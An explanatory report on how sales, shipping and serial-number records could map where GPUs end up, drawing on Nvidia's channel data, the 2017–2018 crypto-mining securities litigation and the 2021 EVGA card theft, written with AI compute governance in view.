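# What Sales Records Reveal About Where GPUs End Up

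## How graphics cards and small servers reach their buyers

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the main chip on a graphics card, and the same kind of chip does most of the world's AI computation. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all the GPUs in personal computers, but most owners bought theirs from someone else. Other companies mount the chips on cards, which then reach buyers through wholesalers, computer makers and shops. Each of these companies keeps sales records because it has to collect payment and ship the right product.

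Interest in those records comes from AI governance. Most schemes for monitoring AI development assume that it happens in large data centres that a regulator can find, so they miss GPUs scattered among many small owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". Low-communication training methods make scattered GPUs more useful because they can cut the synchronisation between groups of GPUs by a factor of up to about 500. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls for a precise estimate of how much computing power consumer GPUs and small clusters could supply together.

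### The layers of the channel

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the company's accounts for the year to January 2026, divides buyers into two groups. Direct customers buy from Nvidia. They include distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI developers, system integrators (which build complete machines around GPUs) and board partners such as Asus, MSI and Zotac, which buy GPU chips and sell finished cards under their own brands. Indirect customers buy through direct customers. Cloud companies and AI developers appear in both groups, presumably because the same firm may buy some GPUs from Nvidia and others in servers built by another company.

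A distributor is a wholesaler that buys from manufacturers and sells to resellers and retailers, rarely to the person who will use the product. AI chips have only a few big distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and describes a much more diffuse network of small resellers below them all over the world. This description comes from Grunewald's earlier article, *How banned AI chips end up in China*.

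The distributor TD Synnex has more than 150,000 active reseller customers, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. They include retailers, which serve mostly individuals, value-added resellers, which configure, install or support the hardware they sell, system integrators, government resellers and firms that run computers on their clients' behalf. Many of these customers also buy from rival distributors, and the larger ones buy certain products straight from the manufacturer, so TD Synnex's complete sales records would show only part of what those customers bought. The layers of the supply chain also overlap, since TD Synnex's Hyve business designs and builds servers for very large data centres.

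Distributors are the layer where sales data is already collected in bulk, because there are so few big ones. The market research firm IDC receives weekly figures from the sales receipts of the largest North American distributors, covering more than 1,000 brands in over 200 product categories. *IT Distribution Revenues Reached a Record $24.3B in Q4 2025* (Flynn, 2026) used these figures to report that distributors' Nvidia-related revenue had risen 165.7% in a year. Such revenue figures are a good measure of how much hardware money passed through distributors but a poor guide to who owns the hardware, because the customer on a distributor's receipt is usually a reseller.

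The biggest buyers can skip both layers. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $49 billion from hyperscalers, the handful of largest cloud and internet companies. It also announced that Amazon's cloud arm would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs over about two years. Everyone involved knows which company will run those GPUs, whether they come directly from Nvidia or through a contract manufacturer.

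Nvidia's accounts show that two direct customers supplied 36% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Gaming products brought in $16.0 billion of the $215.9 billion total, or about 7%, and products for professional workstations brought in another $3.2 billion. Small companies' servers are counted in the $193.7 billion of data-centre revenue, and the annual breakdown does not separate them from the largest companies' purchases. On its August call, Nvidia reported hyperscalers separately from all other data-centre customers, but the second group still combined ordinary businesses with neoclouds, which are companies that rent out GPUs.

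### How many cards

The dispersed end of the market accounts for a much larger share of units than of revenue. Peddie (2026) put worldwide shipments of graphics cards for PCs at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*) and 11.2 million in the third (*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Shipments normally grow in the third quarter, by an average of 13.6% over ten years. In *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, Peddie (2026) attributes the fall to memory prices, which demand from AI data centres had pushed up, and to customers who had bought early to avoid the increases.

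These figures count shipments by manufacturers, known in the trade as sell-in, rather than purchases by users, known as sell-through. Peddie notes that PC makers rebuilt their inventories in the second quarter and then held back, so some of the 12.5 million cards may have sat in warehouses over the summer.

Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a volunteer project in which people lent their computers to science. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs, or 2.5% of the cards that manufacturers now ship in one quarter. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's calculations were very different from AI training, so its total processing speed does not carry over. Most new graphics cards will also be used for games. Still, a small fraction of this market is a lot of hardware, and the stock already in people's homes and offices is far bigger than any quarter's sales. Peddie's second-quarter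 forecast was for 193 million cards in use by 2030.

### What each sale leaves behind

Sales of hardware produce much the same paperwork whatever the product. Companies differ in what they fill in, but these are the usual fields.

| Document | Who writes it | Who | What and how many | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Buyer and seller | Part numbers, quantities, prices | Delivery address, often a separate billing address |
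| Invoice | Seller | The party that owes the money | The same lines, with tax | Billing address, usually the delivery address too |
| Packing list | Seller's warehouse | The recipient | Contents of each box, with serial numbers if the warehouse scans them | Delivery address |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier or shipper | Sender and recipient | Description of the goods, number of packages, weight | Origin and destination |
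| Receiving report | Buyer's warehouse | Supplier | Quantity that arrived, sometimes serial numbers | The warehouse |
| Point-of-sale report | Distributor or retailer, for the manufacturer | The reseller, sometimes the end customer | Part number, units, date of sale | Store, region or postcode |
| Card payment | Shop and payment companies | Shop and card account | An amount and a date, normally no list of goods | Shop's location, often a billing postcode for online orders |

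A gaming card starts as a chip that Nvidia sells to a board partner such as Asus. Asus sends a purchase order and receives an invoice and a shipment with a packing list. The buyer at this stage is a large company that has long dealt with Nvidia and orders in bulk. Asus mounts the chip on a board with memory and a cooler, gives the finished card a serial number, and sells cards by the pallet to a distributor. That sale produces another order and invoice and, if the pallet crosses a border, a waybill or bill of lading.

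The distributor then breaks up the pallet for retailers. Much of this ordering is electronic. edgar.tools' *TD SYNNEX Corp*, a company profile, lists EDI and XML, two formats for sending orders between companies' computers, among the distributor's sales routes. Both parties therefore hold the transaction as structured data, which would make the records easier to combine later. At this point the distributor's file has the retailer's name, the model, the quantity and the address of a shop or regional warehouse.

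When a gamer buys a graphics card in a shop with a payment card, the shop's system records the model, price, time and branch. The payment companies get only an amount and an account number, so they usually can't tell a graphics card from a television at the same price. An online order reveals much more about the buyer, because the retailer needs a name and delivery address to send the parcel. A cash sale in the shop may leave no record of the buyer.

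Point-of-sale reports go back up the supply chain to manufacturers, who use them to plan production and pay rebates. A count of units sold by model and week is enough for both purposes. Asus may well learn that one branch sold forty of a certain card last week without learning who bought them or how many buyers there were.

A **workstation card**, made for professional work such as 3D design, more often reaches its user inside a finished computer. A distributor sells the card to a workstation builder, which installs it in a machine and sells that to, for instance, an architecture practice. Because the practice is a business, the builder's records are more detailed than a shop's. They include a company name, a contact person, an invoice that somebody has to approve, a delivery address and the machine's specification.

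A graphics card can be harder to find in sales records than the workstation it was sold in, because the invoice may have one line for the whole machine and leave the GPU to a separate configuration sheet. The builder has to keep the two documents together if it wants to know later which card went to which client. TD Synnex offers its resellers what it calls multi-level serial number tracking for configured products, which presumably links a machine's serial number to those of the parts inside.

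TD Synnex's report suggests that distributors can sometimes tell more about the end user than their place in the supply chain implies. The company classifies resellers primarily by the kind of end customer they serve, so its customer records may at least distinguish resellers that supply government offices from those that supply households. It also ships products directly to end users on behalf of resellers, who take the orders and pay the distributor. The reseller is listed on the invoice for these sales and the end user on the shipping record, so anyone who collected only invoices would miss the more useful information about who received the product.

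A company such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE gets GPUs from Nvidia, builds an eight-GPU server and sells it to a reseller, sometimes through a distributor. The reseller sells it to a small company that wants to run AI models on its own premises. Because the server costs far more than a gaming PC, the sale normally involves a written quotation, a purchase order, a support contract and a delivery appointment, and someone signs for the server when it arrives.

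Of the three products, the eight-GPU server leaves the best records per GPU. However, a quantity of "1" on the invoice means eight GPUs, and only the product code shows which model they are. To calculate computing power from sales records, an analyst would need a table of every server model and its options, and resellers would have to use the manufacturer's product codes instead of their own.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could use sales and shipping records to trace servers and chips that leave the United States. The auditor would take a random sample of chips and follow each from manufacturer to final facility. The auditor would first compare the purchase order, commercial invoice and buyer's statement of intended use to check that the parties and quantities agree, then use carrier tracking data, waybills and warehouse receiving reports to check that the goods reached the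 destination listed in the first set of documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate the procedure's effectiveness as low because documents can be fake, owners can hide behind several companies, and they consider it infeasible to follow every chip through intermediaries in many countries. They expect the check to work mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

That rating applies to people who are trying to deceive. Most buyers of small servers have no reason to, so the same documents should work considerably better for roughly mapping ordinary ownership. How much better depends on how carefully thousands of small resellers keep their books, which is hard to tell from the outside.

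### Bill-to, ship-to and place of use

Sales systems usually hold two addresses. The bill-to address belongs to whoever pays, and the ship-to address is where the carrier delivers. An ordinary sales record has no field for a third location, the place where the GPU runs.

A small animation studio's server can easily be billed to one place, delivered to another and run in a third. The studio's parent company in Dublin pays the invoice. The reseller sends the server to a contractor's workshop in Manchester, where a technician installs the software. The contractor then drives it to a rented rack in a data centre outside London, and the animators use it from their desks in Bristol. A map based on invoices would put the server's eight GPUs in Ireland, and one based on delivery records would put them in the workshop, which they left within the week, even though nobody hid anything.

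The same thing happens with Nvidia's sales. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, the second of its fiscal year 2026, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22% of its revenue. According to the company's quarterly filing, quoted by the hardware news site Wccftech, customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Wccftech adds that some board partners, including Zotac, manufacture in the region, so part of the Singapore figure came from gaming cards.

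One quarter later, Nvidia switched from reporting revenue by billing address to reporting it by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers more representative. The change solved the Singapore problem but created a similar one in Taiwan, where many server manufacturers have their headquarters. Customers headquartered in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre portion of that revenue was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. In the note to its accounts, Nvidia also warns that the end customer and the shipping location may both differ from the headquarters location.

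Nvidia can make that estimate because its largest end customers are few and it deals with them constantly. The reseller who sold the animation studio its server could make a similar estimate with a phone call. A distributor two steps up, with 150,000 resellers as customers, would have to ask the resellers, and some of them would have to ask their own customers. Even a correct answer can soon be out of date, and the original seller's records would not show the change. Avellar and Grunewald point out that once chips have left the exporter's control, a new holder can resell them, transfer them or build them into a larger cluster.

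## Nvidia's channel data and the cryptocurrency miners of 2017–2018

In 2017 and 2018, cryptocurrency miners bought so many of Nvidia's gaming cards that investors began to ask how much of the company's growth depended on them. Miners run computers on repetitive calculations that verify a currency's transactions, and receive newly issued coins in return. The dispute over what Nvidia knew about these buyers, much of which concerned unsold cards, lasted eight years. The court papers describe the company's sales data in more detail than GPU companies normally make public.

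### Counting cards in the channel

Sell-in (shipments into the channel) and sell-through (sales out of it, ideally to end users) both cover a fixed period, such as a quarter. Channel inventory is whatever has gone in and not yet come out, such as cards in distributors' warehouses and on shop shelves. One identity connects them:

closing inventory = opening inventory + sell-in − sell-through

Suppose the channel holds 100,000 cards at the start of a 13-week quarter, receives another 300,000 and sells 250,000. It ends the quarter with 150,000 cards, which would last 7.8 weeks at the quarter's average pace of about 19,200 sales a week. A manufacturer can also work out sell-through from its own shipments and the stock its distributors report, without seeing any receipts.

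The calculation counts only cards, so the result is the same whether 250,000 gamers bought one card each or a mining company bought 100,000 and gamers bought the other 150,000. But if the mining company later stops buying and the gamers carry on as before, sales fall to 150,000 cards a quarter. The stock that looked like less than eight weeks' supply will last 13 weeks, and a manufacturer that planned production around the old rate is already making too many cards.

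Where a sale is counted also matters. When a distributor sells a card to a shop, the sale is sell-through for the distributor and sell-in for the shop. A manufacturer that gets reports only from distributors may think sales are strong while unsold cards pile up in shops.

### The boom and the glut

Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), which sets out the US securities regulator's findings against Nvidia. GPUs were good at mining Ether, so miners bought large numbers of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. In May 2017 Nvidia launched a separate GPU for miners, which the SEC calls the CMP (cryptomining processor) and the investors call the Crypto SKU (a SKU is a product with its own stock code).

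Nvidia reported revenue from the mining product in a small segment made up mostly of low-end chips for other manufacturers' devices. It reported revenue from GeForce cards in the Gaming segment, whoever bought them. Gaming revenue rose 52% year over year in May to July 2017 and 25% year over year in the next three months.

Analysts kept asking how much of this growth came from miners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) collects Nvidia's replies. In August 2017 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the mining product had brought in about $150 million and served the large majority of mining demand, though small miners still bought GeForce cards "here and there". In November the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that GeForce cards had met a portion of the demand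 that was "difficult to quantify". In February 2018 Kress said that mining had helped push channel inventory of gaming GPUs below its historical level. In May Huang said that miners had bought a lot of GPUs and driven up prices, so that many gamers couldn't buy one.

Then mining became less profitable. On August 16, 2018, Nvidia forecast no further revenue from miners. Its own inventory had grown by more than 36%, to $1.09 billion, not counting the cards that distributors and shops already held. When an analyst asked about excess stock, Huang called Nvidia "masters at managing our channel".

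Three months later, on November 15, Nvidia announced that gaming revenue had fallen short because channel inventory left over from the mining boom was selling more slowly than expected. It planned to cut sell-in of its mid-range Pascal-generation cards to nearly zero during the current quarter and wait for sell-through to clear the stock. According to the investors, Nvidia said this would take at least 12 weeks and cost $600 million in revenue. The share price fell 28.5% in two trading days.

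Nvidia blamed the delay on card prices falling slowly. Sellers were hoping for another mining boom, and buyers were waiting for lower prices or the next generation of GPUs. Analysts at Morgan Stanley thought miners must have accounted for more demand in late 2017 and early 2018 than Nvidia had indicated, and that the channel had then restocked too heavily. These explanations could both be true. If distributors had based their orders on sales that included miners, they would have ordered too much, as in the example above, and slow price cuts would have made the surplus last longer.

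### The SEC order and the investors' suit

In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty to the SEC, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Nvidia had information indicating that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its Gaming revenue from May to October 2017, but left this out of its reports for those two quarters. The reports did mention mining as a source of revenue in another segment, which gave the impression that it hardly affected Gaming.

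In its order, the SEC accepted that Nvidia could not track which gaming GPUs miners had bought, or when. But sales staff, particularly in China, had reported large increases in demand from miners, and other employees had used "various assumptions" to estimate the effect on revenue. The SEC penalised Nvidia for failing to disclose what this information, taken together, implied.

Investors had sued earlier, in December 2018. The lead plaintiffs were a Swedish fund manager, E. Öhman J:or Fonder, and a Dutch pension fund, PGB. They alleged that Nvidia and Huang had misled shareholders about where demand for GeForce cards came from. The trial judge dismissed the complaint in 2020 and an amended version in 2021. In *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claims against Nvidia and Huang but not those against Kress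 and another executive. Judge William Fletcher wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented.

Nvidia took the case to the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear it and heard arguments from both sides. On December 11, 2024, in *NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*, the Court dismissed the appeal in one sentence "as improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The justices gave no reasons and left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

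In March 2026 the trial judge allowed the suit to proceed on behalf of everyone who had bought Nvidia shares between August 10, 2017 and November 15, 2018. A mediator recommended a $290 million settlement in September, both sides accepted within days, and the investors asked the court for preliminary approval on November 24, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, the case page of the investors' law firm, BLB&G. *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hearing is due on February 4, 2027, that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and that its insurers will pay most of the money.

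No jury has tested the following account of Nvidia's data, and there will be no trial if the judge approves the settlement. The Ninth Circuit had to assume that the investors' plausible allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

### What Nvidia's own data could show

The investors' most important witness was an unnamed former employee who had been a senior account manager in China for more than ten years and left in December 2017. According to this witness, Nvidia closely tracked who was buying its GPUs, including those who bought from its partners and from companies further down the distribution chain. Managers in every region collected sales data and entered it into a central global database, which identified and quantified miners' demand for GeForce cards. The witness also wrote weekly emails about the number of GeForce cards going to miners.

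An Nvidia community manager in Moscow said that one retailer had sold 2,000 Nvidia GPUs to a single customer for mining, and estimated that miners were buying half of the gaming GPUs sold in Russia by the first half of 2018. A product director at the company's California headquarters recalled groups of miners coming in about twice a month to ask for cheap gaming cards in bulk. Nvidia sent them to a distributor.

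In an internal presentation from September 2017, Nvidia's China team put sales of GeForce cards to Chinese miners at 1.5 million between January and September. One slide listed ten large mining companies, with each owner's name and phone number or email address, the GPUs the company already had and its expected monthly demand. Nvidia's staff therefore had something close to an ownership record for at least those ten companies.

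The investors also pointed to GeForce Experience, a program that came with GeForce cards. The former account manager said it showed Nvidia in real time how people were using their GPUs, and that a senior director had talked about using it to track mining. Unlike sales records, this data would show how cards were used after they were sold. But it was probably incomplete, because GeForce Experience ran only on Windows and mainly served to update drivers and adjust game settings, so the owner of a warehouse full of mining machines had little reason to install it.

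Nvidia answered that a buyer's purpose is hard to observe at the sale. Huang told analysts in August 2018 that gamers could mine while they slept, so it was hard to say whether they had bought a card for games or for mining. In court, Nvidia objected that the investors had not alleged that Huang or Kress ever received the China presentation, or explained how the China team arrived at its estimates and why anyone should rely on them. A person who identified himself as another of the investors' witnesses, a former employee, swore that he had not made several of the statements attributed to him, and Fletcher relied on none of that witness's evidence against Huang.

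Borja (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that Nvidia can hardly track who buys a retail card and why, but that it was clear in 2017 that many of the cards were going to miners. The evidence fits this view. The same former account manager recalled mining companies ordering 50,000 or 100,000 GeForce GPUs at a time, far too many for a gamer. But a student who buys two cards and mines on one of them looks like any other customer. Nvidia could therefore have had good data on the largest miners and nearly useless data on the smallest, so its total would have depended on a guess about those in between.

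If the former account manager's description is right, Nvidia was already doing by hand much of the work needed to map GPU ownership. Regional staff asked companies further down the supply chain who their customers were and put the answers in one database. Nvidia had no legal power to demand this information, but distributors and board partners presumably shared it to stay on good terms with their main supplier.

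### Why outside estimates differed

People outside Nvidia had only one firm figure, the $602 million in revenue from the mining product between May 2017 and July 2018. They had to infer how many GeForce cards had gone to miners.

The investors hired Prysm Group, an economic consultancy, which estimated miners' GPU purchases from public hash rates. A cryptocurrency network's hash rate is the total number of calculations its miners perform per second. Prysm measured how much the peak hash rates of the three most popular GPU-mined currencies rose from each quarter to the next. It divided the increase by the hash rate of one GeForce GTX 1060, Nvidia's cheapest suitable card, and concluded that miners must have added at least 16.9 million GPUs. It attributed 69% of them, or about 11.7 million, to Nvidia, and multiplied that number by the card's recommended price less 33% for the retailer's markup.

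Prysm estimated mining revenue of $1.728 billion over the five quarters to July 2018. It subtracted the $602 million that Nvidia had reported and attributed the remaining $1.126 billion to GeForce cards in the Gaming segment. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the investors, had already published an estimate of $1.95 billion for the six quarters to July 2018, about $1.35 billion more than Nvidia had reported.

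Some of Prysm's choices made its estimate lower. It compared peaks, which assumes that every GPU from one quarter was still mining in the next, so it counted no replacements. Its 33% deduction for retail markup was also well above the industry norm of under 10%. The 69% share is harder to defend, because it came from Jon Peddie Research figures for August 2016 to January 2017, before the boom began. RBC used 75%, which would raise Prysm's estimate of undisclosed revenue by 13%, to about $1.28 billion.

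A bigger problem is that hash rate measures use, not purchases. When someone started mining with a gaming card they already owned, the hash rate rose but Nvidia sold nothing. If one in ten of the 16.9 million GPUs were such cards, the estimated undisclosed revenue would drop by about 15%. Gamers who mined overnight would have inflated Prysm's estimate, as well as making it harder to separate gaming sales from mining sales in Nvidia's records.

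Fletcher was reassured by how closely the two studies agreed. Scaling RBC's $1.35 billion from 18 months to 15 gives $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's result. But this assumes that mining revenue was spread evenly over the period. Only RBC counted February to April 2017, when Ether's price was just starting to rise and the mining product did not yet exist. That quarter probably contributed much less than a sixth of RBC's total, so the studies agree less closely than the arithmetic suggests. They still support the view that miners spent more on GeForce cards than on the mining product. Sanchez objected that Prysm had relied on generic market research and on assumptions that were unreliable or undisclosed.

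Financial analysts who followed Nvidia at the time disagreed even more. Their highest estimates of mining's share of Gaming revenue were 12.6% for May to July 2017 and 25.3% for November 2017 to January 2018, while many others were far lower. (Prysm's figure for May to July was 17%.) The District Court gave the individual estimates little weight because mining demand was so hard to measure. According to the investors' own expert, the analysts' average was substantially below Nvidia's internal estimates, which are redacted in the public version of the order.

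### How market trackers count

An analyst could have bought a better number from a market research firm. Three kinds of firm track graphics cards, each counting at a different point in the channel.

Jon Peddie Research's sell-in figures are good for comparing Nvidia with AMD, or desktop cards with other kinds of GPU. IDC produces its distributor sales figures with the Global Technology Distribution Council (GTDC), the distributors' trade association. Retail panels, such as Circana's in the United States, collect checkout data from participating shops and scale it up to estimate the whole market.

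| Tracker | What it counts | Geography | Type of customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Peddie Research | Suppliers' shipments | Mostly worldwide totals | Only what the product implies, such as games or workstation use |
| IDC with the GTDC | Distributors' sales | The distributor's market, such as North America | Resellers, sometimes grouped by kind |
| Retail panels | Sales at the checkout | Country, often region or chain | Shoppers in general, without names |

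These trackers would have recorded the purchases that Nvidia's former employees described in different ways. The Chinese mining companies placed their orders of up to 100,000 GPUs with Nvidia's partners. If the partners filled them directly, the cards never passed through a distributor or a shop, so the second and third methods would have missed them, while the first would have counted them as ordinary gaming shipments. The miners who came to Nvidia's headquarters ended up at a distributor, where their purchases would at least have appeared as unusually large sales. A retail panel that included the Moscow shop would have recorded the sale of 2,000 cards, but not that one person had bought them all.

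Combining the three would help somewhat. If shipments rise much faster than sales at distributors and shops, the extra cards are either piling up in the channel or going to buyers who bypass it. In late 2017 it would have been reasonable to conclude that buyers were bypassing the channel, because channel inventory was low. By the autumn of 2018, cards were piling up. An analyst would need stock figures to tell these cases apart, and even then would learn only that unseen buyers existed and roughly how many cards they had taken.

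### Selling miners a different product

A manufacturer can also make its sales data more informative by selling miners their own product, because the product code on an ordinary invoice then shows the buyer's purpose. Nvidia did this in 2017 mainly to capture miners' business while keeping gaming cards for gamers, but the new product also gave it a separate count of mining sales.

A chart by Nvidia's China team shows the difference. It covers sales to miners there from April to July 2017, and for July it lists 271,884 mining GPUs and 100,000 GeForce GPUs. The GeForce figure is plainly an estimate. Fletcher and Sanchez drew opposite conclusions from the chart. Sanchez pointed out that the mining product accounted for 73% of the July total, which supported what Huang had told analysts. Fletcher replied that over all four months, miners in China had bought 840,000 GeForce GPUs and 485,878 mining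 GPUs.

Prysm's estimates give a longer view. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the last row combines two quarters.

| Period | Mining product, reported | GeForce cards to miners, estimated | Mining product's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | 150 | 199 | 43% |
| August–October 2017 | 70 | 229 | 23% |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 75 | 466 | 14% |
| February–July 2018 | 307 | 232 | 57% |

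The mining product's share was lowest when Ether was close to its peak. Sales of the product fell over the second half of 2017 while total spending by miners rose by more than half, so those sales were a misleading guide to mining activity. But the District Court found from Nvidia's internal figures that the product met most of the demand from miners between February and April 2018.

Miners were willing to buy cards other than the ones Nvidia had designed for them. The former product director recalled Huang acknowledging that they cared only about the lowest cost and would not pay for professional cards. Huang later told analysts that some miners who couldn't get the mining product had bought GeForce cards from shops. Sales of a mining-only product therefore give a minimum for mining demand, and the gap between that minimum and total mining demand changes with prices and supply.

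Nvidia tried to close that gap in February 2021, during the next Ethereum boom. It launched a line of mining cards, the CMP HX, without display outputs, which made them of little use to gamers. It also released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Miners now had a reason to buy cards whose product code identified them as mining hardware, so sales of gaming cards should have become a better guide to the number of gamers. But the limit depended on software, and any miner who got around it could mine at full speed on a card that sales records listed as a gaming product. The limit also did not apply to older GeForce cards, which miners could still buy new or second-hand.

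This kind of limit works only if the card can detect the work it is meant to restrict. Ethereum mining repeated one fixed calculation. AI computation consists largely of multiplying matrices, which newer games also do when they use AI to sharpen their images, so a similar limit for AI would be much harder to design without making the card worse for gamers.

Nvidia has also tried to separate buyers by contract. On January 1, 2018, it changed the licence for GeForce software to forbid its use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency work. The change may have persuaded some companies to buy data-centre GPUs, which are easier to follow in sales records. But it added no information to the records of GeForce sales, and a small company could still run AI models on gaming cards in its own office.

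## Serial numbers, warranty registration and repair returns

On October 29, 2021, thieves stole a shipment of GeForce RTX 30-series graphics cards, with recommended prices from $329.99 to $1,959.99 each, from a truck between San Francisco and a distribution centre in Southern California. The cards belonged to EVGA, an American board partner that left the graphics card business the following year. EVGA product manager Jacob Freeman announced the theft on the company's forum on November 2 (EVGA_JacobF, 2021).

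EVGA knew the serial numbers of the missing cards. It announced that it would not register the cards, honour their warranties or accept them for upgrades, and it let anyone check a serial number on its warranty page. Freeman's colleague EVGA_Lee (2021) explained in *Notice of Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30-Series Graphics Cards* why even an innocent buyer had no cover. EVGA's transferable warranty ran from the day the company shipped a card from one of its own online stores, and a card stolen before its first sale had no such date. EVGA did not announce how many cards it had lost, but customers in the same discussion guessed 1,600 to 2,400, based on the size of a trailer.

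### What the list could find

In January 2022 a customer in Vietnam bought an EVGA RTX 3080 Ti from a well-known computer retailer with a branch in Ho Chi Minh City. According to Tom's Hardware's *EVGA's Stolen GPU Haul Turns Up in Vietnam*, the shop was selling RTX 30-series cards for less than usual, with only a one-month warranty. When the customer installed the card and tried to register it, EVGA's website displayed a notice about the theft, quoted in Digital Trends' *Stolen EVGA graphics cards have been sold by Vietnamese retailer*. Notebookcheck's *A stolen truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 GPUs turns up* reports that the story spread through a Facebook group and that the shop apologised and offered refunds.

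The list worked well here. One registration attempt, made across the Pacific more than two months after the theft, led to a shop that apparently had many of the stolen cards. But EVGA could recognise the card only because it had recorded which serial numbers were on the truck, and because the buyer tried to register the card to get a longer warranty than the shop offered.

A cryptocurrency miner would have had less reason to register a card. Tom's Hardware's *Truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 Graphics Cards Stolen* noted just after the theft that the loss of warranty service might not matter to miners. One EVGA customer predicted that any cards used for mining would be discovered years later, when the miner sold them and a new owner asked for a repair. EVGA would then learn who had the card, but not where it had been used before.

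Another customer suggested that Nvidia put the stolen serial numbers in its next driver, the software that runs the card, and have the driver slow down any card on the list. This would have affected owners who never contacted EVGA. But the driver would have needed to read the serial number on EVGA's label, which it usually can't do on a gaming card.

### The numbers on a card

A graphics card has several identifiers, and some of them identify only the model.

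| Identifier | What it identifies | Where to read it | Who normally records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail barcode number | The model | Box | Shops and distributors |
| Manufacturer's part number | The model and version | Box, label or invoice | Everyone who orders the card |
| Board partner's serial number | One card | Label on the card, often also the box | The board partner, and some sellers |
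| Serial number in the card's memory | One board | Software, mainly on professional cards | Owners who keep an inventory |
| GPU UUID | One GPU | Software | Owners who keep an inventory |

The number in the retail barcode is a Global Trade Item Number (GTIN). GS1 Australia's *Global Trade Item Number (GTIN)* explains that a GTIN identifies a type of product, and that identifying one item also requires a serial number. If a cashier scans only the retail barcode, forty identical graphics cards produce forty identical lines in the sales record. To record which card went to which customer, the shop also has to scan or type in each card's serial number.

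Nvidia's command-line tool for managing GPUs, nvidia-smi, can read a GPU's serial number and its UUID, a long code unique to each GPU. According to the tool's manual, the serial number matches the one printed on the board, but the UUID doesn't match any physical label. Several GPUs on one board may also share a serial number, according to the manual, so counting serial numbers can undercount GPUs.

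According to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the serial number is available only on products with an "inforom", a small permanent memory for configuration data. Other products return an error. Cards for professionals generally have a readable number. For example, *NVLink Not Active on Quadro RTX A5000 Pair Despite Physical Connection*, a help request on Nvidia's developer forum, includes output that lists a workstation card's serial number and UUID.

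Most gaming cards do not report a serial number. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, on the same forum, looked through results posted online and found that GeForce cards always gave "N/A". However, *Obtaining Nvidia GPU S/N via linux cli*, the thread where royce (2020) improved a script for reading these numbers, includes several GeForce GTX 1080 cards that do report one.

The gap causes trouble for people buying second-hand. In 2023 regularname, in *Get serial number using software for Gainward GeForce RTX 3060 Ghost 12GB*, wanted to check that the serial number on a used card matched its label and invoice. Two older GeForce cards returned "Not Supported" instead of a serial number. Another member recalled that EVGA's overclocking program once asked owners to type in the serial number from the label or box because it could not read the number from the card.

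So a company can't use a gaming card's UUID, which it reads through software, to find the card in sales records, and a shop can't get the UUID by scanning the label. A board partner could link the UUID to the serial number on the label by recording both when it tests each card at the factory. The same forum member thought that board partners might have such data, which would connect records of sales to records of use.

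GPU serial numbers are easier to read in servers. Nvidia (2023) describes how an administrator can read them through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server and can be reached over the network. Dell, HPE and Lenovo offer this on some machines. The owner of an eight-GPU server with this feature can list all eight serial numbers without opening the case.

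### Which numbers sellers store

*Print Order Status*, an older customer guide from Tech Data, a distributor that later became part of TD Synnex, describes each field in the distributor's order and invoice data. The fields include the recipient's name and address, the distributor's and manufacturer's item numbers, and the quantities ordered, shipped and returned. They can also include a purchase order number from the reseller's own customer. No field holds the serial number of each unit. Serial numbers would fit more naturally in the separate message for shipments, because warehouse staff choose the actual boxes only after the order arrives.

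Online shops can store a card's serial number when they have a reason to. Amazon's *Find order items that require serial numbers* tells sellers that some products in its Easy Ship delivery service need one so that Amazon can produce warranty documents. Amazon's *ProductSerialNumber* describes another order system that lists serial numbers for each product in a package. Shops can therefore link a buyer to an individual card by filling in a kind of field that already exists. They may also want the number to stop customers from buying a new card and returning an old one in its box.

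Even a careful scan proves only that the shop sold a box, not what was inside it. In 2025 a customer of the American retailer Micro Center opened a sealed Zotac RTX 5090 box and found backpacks. Tom's Hardware's *Dude, where's my GPU?* reports that the shop in Santa Clara then found 31 more boxes like it. PC Gamer's *Over USD90,000 worth of RTX 5090 GPUs have been replaced* reports that Micro Center believed someone had tampered with the boxes at Zotac's factory in China before shipping. Every order, invoice and packing list between the factory and the shop would have listed those 32 boxes as graphics cards.

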